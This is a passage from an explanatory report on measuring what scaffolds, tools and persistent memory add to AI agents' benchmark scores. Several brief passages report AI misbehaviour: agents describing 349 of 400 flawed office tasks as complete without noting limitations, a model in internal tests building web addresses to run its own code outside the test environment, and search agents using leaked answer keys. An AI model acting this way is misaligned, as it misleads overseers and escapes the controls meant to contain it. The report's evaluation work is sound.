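| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
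| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

They report that changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Decomposing the table as the medical study did attributes 88% of the variance to the scaffold, 3% to the model, and the remaining 9% to interaction and noise.

The two studies' results are compatible because they compared different kinds of systems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose models with nearly equal scores and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, while Bulut's leaderboards include weak models from years ago alongside the best recent ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the result depends on which models are included. On their patient-history tasks, the scaffold mattered less than the model across all five models but more across the three in their main results. Evaluators should therefore publish the list of systems along with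 the shares.

The shares also depend on what the evaluator counts as variance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. It attributes 2.65% of the variance to the model and 0.29% to the scaffold. These shares are small because nearly 97% of the total comes from differences between tasks and chance variation between attempts. If we count only the model, the scaffold and their interaction, the shares are 80%, 9% and 11%, close to Bulut's.

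### Why a variance share is not a share of growth

Suppose three scaffolds all score 40% with a certain model in January, and their December versions all score 60% with the same model. The scaffolds' scores don't differ at either date, so their share of the variance is zero both times. But the scaffold updates produced the entire 20-point gain, which variance shares miss because they measure differences between systems rather than change over time.

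Pooling several years of runs, as Bulut does, doesn't fix this. Bulut removed version numbers from scaffold names, so the 2024 and 2026 versions of a scaffold count as the same scaffold. If the newer version appears mainly with newer models, the analysis will tend to attribute the scaffold's improvements to those models.

The direct method is to run old and new versions of the scaffold with the same model. Liu and Han did this with Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. A Claude Code release from a year earlier scored within one task of the current one. They also cite *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which found no significant gain in score across 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, while token use nearly doubled. These results suggest that recent scaffold development has done little to improve success on this kind of coding task. They don't rule out modest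 gains, especially since 45 tasks are too few to reliably detect a 10-point difference.

For a longer period, the team can repeat the two-by-two comparison at each upgrade and add up the contributions. Comparing only the first and last versions would mean running a very old model in a scaffold it was not built for, where it may fail for trivial reasons such as the format of tool calls.

### Large effects and small ones

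Scaffolds also have large effects on benchmarks other than CORE-Bench. Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro differ by 9.5 points between two scaffolds, and some gaps are much larger. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found differences of up to 29.8 points for a single model on SWE-bench Verified, more than the spread of the top thirty entries. On a small version of that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard results reported by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold beat the general one in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench.

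The measured gain from a scaffold depends on the quality of the baseline scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no improvement from Claude Code over METR's own scaffolds for the same model. The tasks differed as well, but a large gain may mostly reflect a poor baseline. Sometimes a scaffold scores poorly just because of how it is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

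Liu and Han compared three mature scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, across seven models to test whether changing the scaffold altered more results than rerunning the same system. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun and a typical change of scaffold each altered 13% of outcomes, while changing the model altered 26%. On 445 other tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

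OpenCode was an exception with two models. It was 8 to 9 points behind the others with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. The first gap probably arose because Claude Code asked the model to continue when its reply reached the length limit, while OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that limit, and all but one failed.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in medicine. On calculation and patient-history questions, scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced any answer than in answer quality. Among questions that every scaffold answered, average scores mostly differed by 2 to 6 points, while answer rates differed by as much as 54 points. Recording the answer rate separately can therefore show whether a scaffold improved the answers or only made it more likely that there was one.

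Changing the scaffold often affects token use far more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, although success rates for a given model differed by only 0 to 8 points. In Dan and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in all three.

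These costs are hard to predict from a scaffold's design. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps instead of 104 and the scaffold resent a growing history each time. A team that records only success rates will miss a scaffold upgrade that halves the cost and so allows twice as many attempts on the same budget.

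### Do scaffold gains fade as models improve?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubt that stronger models will leave the scaffold less to do by managing their own context and recovering from their own mistakes. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved, and that better scaffolds still add several points to recent models' scores.

Some evidence suggests that the scaffold matters less as models get stronger. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, changing the scaffold shifted the success rate by 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest of the three open models, but by only 1.7 points for Kimi K3 and 0.9 for GLM-5.3.

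Part of this narrowing is an effect of the ceiling. A model that already solves 96% of tasks can't gain 7.5 points. Comparing failures makes the sizes easier to judge:

| Model | Failures in the worst scaffold | Failures in the best scaffold | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15.9% | 8.4% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 3.4% | 23% |

By this measure, the scaffold helped Kimi K3 almost as much as it helped Inkling. The estimate for Kimi K3 is rough because it rests on a difference of 11 tasks out of 642, but the apparent trend in points is no more reliable.

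The scaffold's benefit doesn't shrink steadily with newer models on CORE-Bench either. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code added 14 points for Sonnet 4, 18 for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 for Opus 4.5. On the corrected benchmark, the same move raised Opus 4.5's score by about 8 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by about 8. Those last two figures can't establish that the benefit is shrinking, because they come from runs with different reasoning settings and only 39 tasks.

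A scaffold matters most when the model hits a limit that the scaffold can ease. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a coding agent a context window of only 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and responding when the agent was stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same changes also helped three other models without further tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off one part of a scaffold at a time. Under a reduced context limit, Qwen3.6 ran out of context in 67 of 72 browser episodes when it had no summaries of older history, and its success rate fell by 39 points. At their normal limits, the commercial and open-source scaffolds summarised history in only 2 to 5% of episodes, so summarising could explain very little of the difference between them. Removing an explicit plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's browser success rate by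 18 points but made no clear difference to Qwen3.6's.

Larger context windows should therefore make some scaffold features unnecessary for today's tasks, though longer tasks may make them useful again. To test whether a scaffold's advantage fades, an evaluator would run the same two scaffolds with several generations of models on tasks that none of the models is close to mastering. Changing the benchmark or baseline scaffold between generations would make the results impossible to interpret.

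### Teams of agents

Some scaffolds run several copies of a model, or several different models, and combine their work. For example, a main agent might have one subagent search the code while another writes tests. A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, so if the team does better on the same tasks, the improvement may come from its larger token budget rather than better organisation.

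An evaluator can separate the two by adding comparisons with the same total number of tokens. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Setup | Total tokens per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 million | 50% |
| One agent | 4 million | 58% |
| Four independent agents, with one answer selected | 4 million | 57% |
| Team of four that divides the work | 4 million | 60% |

The team scores 10 points higher than the original agent, but a single agent could have gained 8 of those points by using the same number of tokens, which leaves only 2 for teamwork. The team might still be worth using if it finishes much faster, so the record should also include elapsed time.

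Giving scaffolds the same step limit doesn't ensure that they do the same amount of work. In Liu and Han's experiments, the limit applied only to the main conversation and excluded calls by subagents, so one scaffold could do much more work than another under the same limit. Wang and colleagues avoided this by counting every extra model call, such as one that writes a summary, towards the budget.

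Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in Codex with limits of one to nine subagents at once, without matching the compute. On the corrected CORE-Bench, these versions solved 36 to 38 of the 39 tasks, compared with 37 for Codex without subagents. On 19 tasks mostly from other fields, they solved 16 to 18, compared with 17. The results show no clear benefit from subagents, but Codex without them had left only two tasks unsolved on each set, so there was little room to detect one.

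Teams that combine different models also complicate attribution, because there is no single model to credit. Bulut had to put 23 such runs under one "ensemble" label. An evaluator with access to the system can attribute results more precisely by replacing the model in one role at a time, such as the planner, and keeping the others fixed.

### Scaffolds that improve automatically

A program can also search for a better scaffold. It edits the prompts or code, runs the new version on some tasks and keeps the changes that raise the score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite one such search that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks out of 89.

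*AgentSWE* (2026) found less encouraging results when it asked coding agents to improve other agents and tested the improved agents on cases the coding agents had not seen. No coding agent closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. For an agent that started at 60% with a target of 80%, that would be a gain of at most 1 percentage point. The coding agents often fitted their changes to the cases they could see.

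Selecting the highest-scoring scaffold creates a similar problem even without deliberate fitting. Suppose a search tries 30 scaffolds that are all equally good, and run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 4 points above the average by luck. The evaluator should therefore choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the gain with fresh runs on another. Testing the scaffold with a second model would show whether the gain is specific to the first.

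The search also uses computation that isn't included in the final system's token count. Testing 30 scaffolds on 60 tasks, with five attempts per task at $2 per attempt, costs $18,000. That is $18 per task if spread over 1,000 later tasks, or 18 cents per task over 100,000. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should give the old scaffold the same budget per task as the new one, then check whether it would have matched the new one if the search money were added to its budget.

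## Measuring what tools add

Some tasks are possible without tools but easier with them. For example, a model can answer an exam question from memory or look it up. An evaluator can measure how much tools raise the score on these tasks. Other tasks, such as booking a table through a reservation service, are impossible without a tool, so the evaluator instead has to measure how well the system chooses tools, calls them and combines their results.

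### The same model with and without tools

Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion weights, was an early demonstration of what tools can add. Its developers trained it further to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that it then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. The further training took about 0.1% as much compute as the pretraining, but it changed the weights, so comparing Toolformer with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. To isolate it, an evaluator runs the same weights on the same questions with and without tools, under the same token budget.

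Developers now publish such pairs of scores for Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions are meant to resist a quick web search. The scores for the table's last three models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and those for the three before come from a compilation by R&D World (2026). The Grok 4 scores are as cited by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models with the same version number share weights and differ only in safeguards. The last column divides the gain from tools by the failure rate without them, because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix.

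| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

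The gain from tools has not grown on this benchmark, and it is smallest for the newest model, even as a share of the remaining failures. Changes in the test may explain some of the decline. A web summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Mythos Preview's limit with tools as 3 million tokens, with regular compaction, while Fable 5.1 had 1 million and no compaction. Mythos 5's scores were 59.0% and 64.5% in June, about a point higher than the figures Anthropic gave in September. Establishing a trend would require rerunning the older models under the newer rules.

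The effect of tools varies much more between benchmarks than between the three models Anthropic tested. The benchmarks covered reading specialised charts (Chartography), writing code for three-dimensional parts from pictures (BenchCAD), and answering professional questions about long documents (GDP.pdf). With tools, the model could run code and crop images in a working environment that contained the files. BenchCAD's score is the share of volume that the generated part and the correct part have in common.

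| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 100 | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | 1,000 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.437 → 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% | 85.4% → 85.1% |

Tools raised scores on Chartography by 44 to 53 points, depending on the model, and removed 75 or 76% of failures for all three models. Fable 5.1 had a smaller gain because it reads more charts correctly without tools, so the smaller gain doesn't show that it uses them less well. On BenchCAD, a model with tools can build its part, look at the result and correct it. Tools made almost no difference to Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, probably because it could already read the documents directly.

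A "with tools" score usually involves several tools at once, so the evaluator has to remove them one at a time to find which one helped. The evaluator should also compare scores at equal cost, because a tool can replace some of the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that letting models crop and analyse charts with code could be much cheaper than letting them think for longer.

When a task is impossible without a tool, an evaluator can swap one tool for another. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), agents edited Excel, Word and PowerPoint files through a browser, then did the same tasks by writing code. The top models scored only 2 to 3 points higher with code, but the cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Claude Opus 5.5.

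### What a tool benchmark checks

Suppose a customer asks a restaurant's assistant to move Friday's table for four to Saturday at seven and apply the member discount. The assistant has to choose the right tools, for example one that looks up the customer's membership and another that changes a reservation. It has to fill in the arguments, the details a tool needs, such as the date, time and number of people. It also has to call the tools in a workable order, because it can't change a reservation before finding it. If seven o'clock is full, the tool returns an error, and the assistant should offer another time instead of repeating the request. At the end, the database should show one reservation for the customer on Saturday and none on Friday, with nothing changed that the customer didn't ask for.

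Merin, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *MOMENTO*, score several of these steps separately on 161 service tasks. They check the final database, the reply to the customer, and whether the assistant called the expected tools in the expected order. They compare the arguments of calls that change data, but the results of calls that only look something up, since two different queries can return the same information.

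GPT-5.4-mini gave a satisfactory reply in 95.2% of runs but left the database in the correct state in only 85.7%. So in at least 9.5% of runs, the reply was satisfactory but the database was wrong. The most common failure for all five models was a missing or incorrect tool call. The calls they left out were mostly checks, such as looking up a customer's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues suggest that the models relied on information from earlier sessions that might no longer be true.

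A check of the final database can miss a skipped step. If the customer is still a member, an assistant that skipped the membership check leaves the same database as one that made it. But a benchmark that requires a fixed sequence of calls may fail an assistant that completes the task in another valid way. The sensible compromise is to base the main score on the final state, and to require a particular call only when skipping it would be a mistake even if the final state is correct.

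### Current benchmarks and their limits

The table gives leading scores published between June and December 2026. In all of these benchmarks, agents have to complete work in software applications.

| Benchmark | Design | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | 108 tasks in office work, online shops, data analysis and web research; more than 600 tools in 32 applications | Claude Opus 5: 80.6%; Claude Opus 4.8: 79.9% |
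| AutomationBench | Business workflows in a simulated company with 47 applications; the agent must find the right functions by searching | Claude Fable 5.1: 31.4%; Claude Opus 5: 26.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Computer use, older version | Claude Mythos Preview: 85.4%; Claude Mythos 5: 85.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long tasks on a live Linux computer, using screenshots, mouse and keyboard; up to 500 actions | Claude Fable 5.1: 41.7% fully completed, 77.9% with partial credit |
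| Artificial Analysis' office tasks | 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint through a browser | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5: 98% |

The office tasks are saturated. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make them harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models. These models lost points mostly on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. OSWorld-Verified no longer separates the strongest Claude models either, since Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 all scored between 85.0% and 85.4%.

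Toolathlon scores are further from the maximum, but the benchmark also no longer separates the leading models. Four Claude models scored between 77.8% and 80.6%, and the newest, Fable 5.1, scored lowest. With 108 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 4 points. Safety filters also stopped four of Fable 5.1's 324 runs, which lowered its score by up to 1.2 points.

Models still score well below the maximum on AutomationBench and on the strict measure of OSWorld 2.0. Claude's AutomationBench score rose from 17.1% with Fable 5 to 31.4% with Fable 5.1, but Anthropic notes that Fable 5 received a zero whenever its safeguards intervened. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from fewer blocked tasks. An evaluator can separate this effect from gains in capability by recording how many runs the safeguards stopped.

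The gap between the two OSWorld 2.0 scores shows why benchmark reports need to state the scoring rule. An agent that meets nine of ten equally weighted requirements on every task would get 90% with partial credit and zero under strict scoring. Speed also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores shouldn't be ranked against Anthropic's unless both companies used the same release of the tasks, because Anthropic says its results aren't comparable with those from earlier releases.

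The agents' own reports are still unreliable. In the office tests, 400 finished attempts lost points, and the agents reported 349 of them as done without mentioning any limitation.

### Measuring breadth

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a system would handle new tools, longer jobs or a recently changed service. The following measures would test each of these separately. Their results are invented.

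| Measure | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tools | Build 50 new tools, provide only their documentation, and count those the system uses correctly in at least four of five runs | 40 of 50 |
| Length of call chains | Build tasks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls, each needing the result of the one before, and estimate the length at which half the runs succeed | 30 calls |
| Recovery | Make one call fail, then divide the success rate by the rate on the same tasks without the failure | 60% ÷ 75% = 80% |
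| Changed interface | Rename the functions and arguments, update the documentation, then divide in the same way | 72% ÷ 75% = 96% |

The count of unfamiliar tools depends on how many the evaluator built, so the share, 80%, is the better figure to track. The evaluator must keep the tools private, because later models may be trained on anything published. Repeating the test with hundreds of irrelevant tools available is useful because a system may use a tool well when it is the only one offered but fail to find it in a long list.

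Calculating success on long tasks from an ordinary benchmark is only a rough substitute for testing chain length, because it assumes that every step succeeds independently with the same probability $q$. Under that assumption, the chance of completing a task with $n$ steps is $q^n$. Fable 5.1 solved 77.8% of Toolathlon runs with an average of 23.7 turns, which gives a $q$ of about 98.9% per turn. At that rate, it would complete about half of tasks that need 65 turns.

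Toolathlon's repeated runs suggest this calculation is wrong. If failures occurred at random in this way, the model would succeed three times out of three on about 47% of tasks ($0.778^3$), but it did so on 73.1%. The failures are concentrated in particular tasks, probably because those tasks contain something the model can't do, so the average is a poor guide to how success falls with length. To measure that, the evaluator needs tasks that differ in length but use equally difficult calls.

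To test recovery, the evaluator should include two kinds of failure. In one, the service rejects the request and makes no reservation. In the other, the service makes the reservation but the confirmation never arrives. Retrying is right in the first case, but in the second it could leave the customer with two tables, so the system should check whether the reservation exists before trying again. The evaluator can use the logs to tell whether a failure came from poor recovery, like GPT-4o's on ComtradeBench, or from a lack of knowledge.

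The office tasks roughly test how models handle a changed interface. The top models' scores moved by only 2 to 3 points when code replaced the browser. But models have had a lot of exposure to both interfaces, so this is weak evidence that they could handle an unfamiliar one.

### When search finds the answer key

Web search can raise a model's score by helping it find useful evidence or by exposing the benchmark's answers. Wang and colleagues looked for such leaks when Tongyi Deep Research, a research agent from Alibaba, answered six sets of medical questions. They used web addresses to detect search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, overlapping text to detect pages that contain the question or its source, and a language model to detect pages that contain both the question and the correct answer. On one benchmark that people had also checked, the language model found 83% of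 the answer leaks and raised no false alarms.

The problem was worst on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The agent found a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the others. If the two groups are otherwise equally difficult, the leaks raised the total score by about 2.5 points. Search raised the score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so leaks would account for about a sixth of the gain.

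Wang and colleagues also report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but the evidence for this figure is weak. The agent answered 24.8% of all 149 questions correctly, compared with 20.8% of the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious page. Those 77 questions may have been harder, and the score on so few questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The agent's searches turned up a leaked answer to only three questions. Even if it would have failed all three without the leaks, they added at most about 2 of the 9.4 points gained from search.

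Counting leaks can also exaggerate their effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could hardly have helped much. Restricting search to trusted sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

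The most direct way to measure the effect is to run the same questions again with the leaking pages blocked, as Cursor did for coding tasks. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the benchmark. A second model then reads every transcript, and if it confirms that the agent took an answer from such a site, Anthropic marks that answer wrong. Anthropic also lets the agent open only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. In internal tests with an unrestricted tool, a model could build addresses that ran its own code through public websites, outside the test environment.

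### Changing services, simulated users and tools that do too much

Live services change between runs. A task that asks for a company's share price has a different answer next week, and a website can move the page an agent needs. Anthropic therefore replays a saved copy of the financial data in its Toolathlon runs. Some of the benchmark's checks still fail every model, for example because the expected answer refers to a code repository that has since changed its name. Evaluators who can't freeze a service should test the old and new systems on the same day.

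The connection to the tools can also break. The public Toolathlon leaderboard counts a run as a failure if the scaffold produced no record of the agent doing anything. This happened in 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 runs and explains most of the difference between its public score of 76.2% and Anthropic's 79.9%.

Benchmarks for customer service usually have another model play the customer, and that model can make mistakes. *MOMENTO* uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is also one of the models it tests. If the simulated customer asks for the wrong day, even a good assistant will fail. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, and the evaluator finds from the logs that the customer's mistakes caused 6 of the 30 failures. Without those 6 runs, the success rate is 74%. The evaluator has to check the successes too, because a simulated customer can also give away information that the assistant should have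 looked up.

Sometimes a tool does the hardest part of the task. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about tables in old US Treasury documents. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% in Anthropic's setup, which supplies text already extracted from the documents. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights but scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the benchmark, had it read the pages as images. Other differences between the two setups may explain some of the gap, but reading the pages is clearly part of the difficulty. An evaluator can test for this by giving the same tool to a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores nearly as well, the tool probably accounts for most of the performance.

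## Measuring what persistent memory adds

The bug-fixing system saved a note that a project's tests fail unless a certain database is running. The note adds capability only if later sessions go better because of it, and an evaluator can't learn that by checking whether the system still has the note.

### How systems carry information between sessions

In the simplest method, the scaffold puts the transcripts of all earlier sessions into each new prompt, compacting them when they no longer fit. A system can instead save notes, which take up less room but lose any details the model didn't write down. With retrieval, the scaffold stores many separate entries, searches them by keyword or meaning, and adds only the relevant ones to the prompt. An agent can also write reusable skills, such as a script that starts the database and then runs the tests. Some systems update their weights from experience,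 but that counts as training here.

### Recall, use and learning

An evaluator could check recall by asking the system which database the tests need. To check whether the system can use an earlier session to complete a later task, the evaluator could give it a new bug in the same project and see whether it starts the database first. To check learning, the evaluator would give it a long series of bugs and measure whether it gets better at fixing bugs, including ones that its notes don't mention.

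*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) identifies four steps between a stored fact and a better result. The entry has to remain in memory, the scaffold has to retrieve it, the model has to take it into account, and doing so has to improve the outcome. If each step works 90% of the time, memory helps in about 66% of the cases where it could. Recall tests, which usually supply a long past conversation and questions about it, mostly check the first two steps.

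*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current memory systems as close to the ceiling on LoCoMo, a widely used recall test. Scores can be lower on other recall tests or in other setups. In one experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a small open model with retrieval answered 35% of questions from another test, LongMemEval, when it could read 512 tokens of retrieved history, and 44% when it could read 2,048.

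MemoryArena (He et al., February 2026) tests whether agents can use remembered information as well as recall it. It has 701 tasks, averaging about seven subtasks each. Every subtask is a separate session, and later ones depend on earlier results. For example, an agent buys six products that must be compatible, or plans a trip for a group whose members join one at a time and refer to each other's plans. The table shows how often GPT-5-mini completed whole tasks with different kinds of memory.

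| Memory | Shopping (150 tasks) | Travel (270) | Web search (221) | Mathematics (40) | Physics (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Keyword retrieval | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |

Retrieval helped most with web search, where a task produces about 122,000 tokens of history. But it can also miss a detail the task depends on. In one shopping task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar, which was incompatible with low-profile wall mounts under the task's compatibility rules. Keyword retrieval returned the rules but not the record of the purchase, so the agent bought a low-profile mount. With the full history, the same model chose correctly.

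Agents often fail to use information even when it is in the prompt. With the full history available, they satisfied 48% of travel constraints at the shortest dependency distance and 15% at the longest. When He et al. added the correct results of earlier subtasks and a summary of useful methods to the full history, success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics but only from 6% to 11% in web search. Keyword retrieval did much better on web search, perhaps because it replaced the long history instead of adding to it.

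The zero scores for travel are partly due to strict scoring. In a rerun with the full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the individual constraints but didn't complete any group's plan. MemoryArena's main results also don't include a run without memory, so they show how often a system finishes dependent tasks but not how much its memory contributed.

### Comparing a system with its own reset copy

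The central measurement is the stateful gain. The evaluator runs a system through a series of tasks while it keeps its memory, then runs the same system on the same tasks and resets it before each one. For task $t$, the gain is

$$g_t=r_t^{\text{stateful}}-r_t^{\text{reset}},$$

where $r$ is the score. As in other paired comparisons, the difficulty of the tasks mostly cancels out. Suppose two systems have these average success rates:

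| System | Reset before each task | Keeps its state | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% | 8 | 16% |
| B | 20% | 38% | 18 | 22.5% |

B learns more from experience than A but still scores 20 points lower, so A is the better choice today. Measuring what memory adds also requires knowing how much each system improves with experience. B might overtake A on a longer series, but only if it keeps improving faster.

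Tasks within one run are not independent, because a wrong note saved on the first task can affect all the later ones. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the whole series several times. Treating 100 consecutive tasks as 100 separate trials would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) applies this comparison to six kinds of work, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only through experience.

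| Task | Length | What the system can learn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database exploration | 40 questions | The meaning of obscure table and column names | Share of the query budget saved |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the code and tests are | Share of the step budget saved |
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true list |
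| Sales prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates across shops and products | One minus the forecast error |
| Cohort studies | 20 reports from five studies | Which traits predict survival | Information gained over a simple average |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Profit per hand |

In database exploration, the system can make up to 15 queries before it answers. If it has already learned where the table is and needs only one query, it scores $1-1/15$, or 0.93. If the reset copy needs three queries, it scores 0.80, so the gain is 0.13. A wrong answer scores zero. Halfway through, a simulated migration renames a table and changes some columns, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

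The scores have different scales, so Asawa and colleagues normalise them before averaging:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}}-\bar r^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{reset}}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}}-r_{\text{ref}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the best achievable score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of GPT-5.4 when reset before each task. The normalised gain $\hat g$ compares a system with its own reset copy, while the normalised reward $\hat r$ compares every system with this GPT-5.4 score. The table gives eight of the twelve results.

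| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
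| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% ± 4.7 | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |

The full-history baseline had the highest reward and gain. ACE cost more than three times as much with the same model and achieved less than half the gain. But Mem0 and the full history had practically the same gain with GPT-5.4, so the results don't show that every dedicated memory system is worse than the full history.

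The notepad results for Sonnet show why evaluators should report both gain and reward. The gain was 18.2%, but the reward was only 3.5% because the system did badly in the notepad scaffold even before it had any notes. The notes mostly made up for that poor start.

Learning curves, which plot score against position in the series, show where the average gain comes from. With the full history, Sonnet's score on sales prediction rose by the third forecast and stayed up, and its score on spectrum monitoring improved steadily. In database exploration, memory mainly prevented complete failures. On the other three tasks, the curves with and without memory were nearly the same.

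Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after a change, such as the migration or a new poker opponent. GPT-5.4 had almost no gain there with either ACE or the full history, so it learned within each stage but carried little into the next.

Later results with the same benchmark are more favourable to selective memory. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) introduces RIKA, a system that stores a claim at once if the environment has directly confirmed it, but waits for more evidence before relying on a generalisation. RIKA earned a higher average normalised reward than keeping the full history in the prompt with all four models tested, including 23.2% against 18.3% with GPT-5.4. RIKA makes extra model calls to extract and check claims, while using the full history means resending long prompts, so a fair comparison would also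 need the total compute for each.

### The Continual Learning Exam

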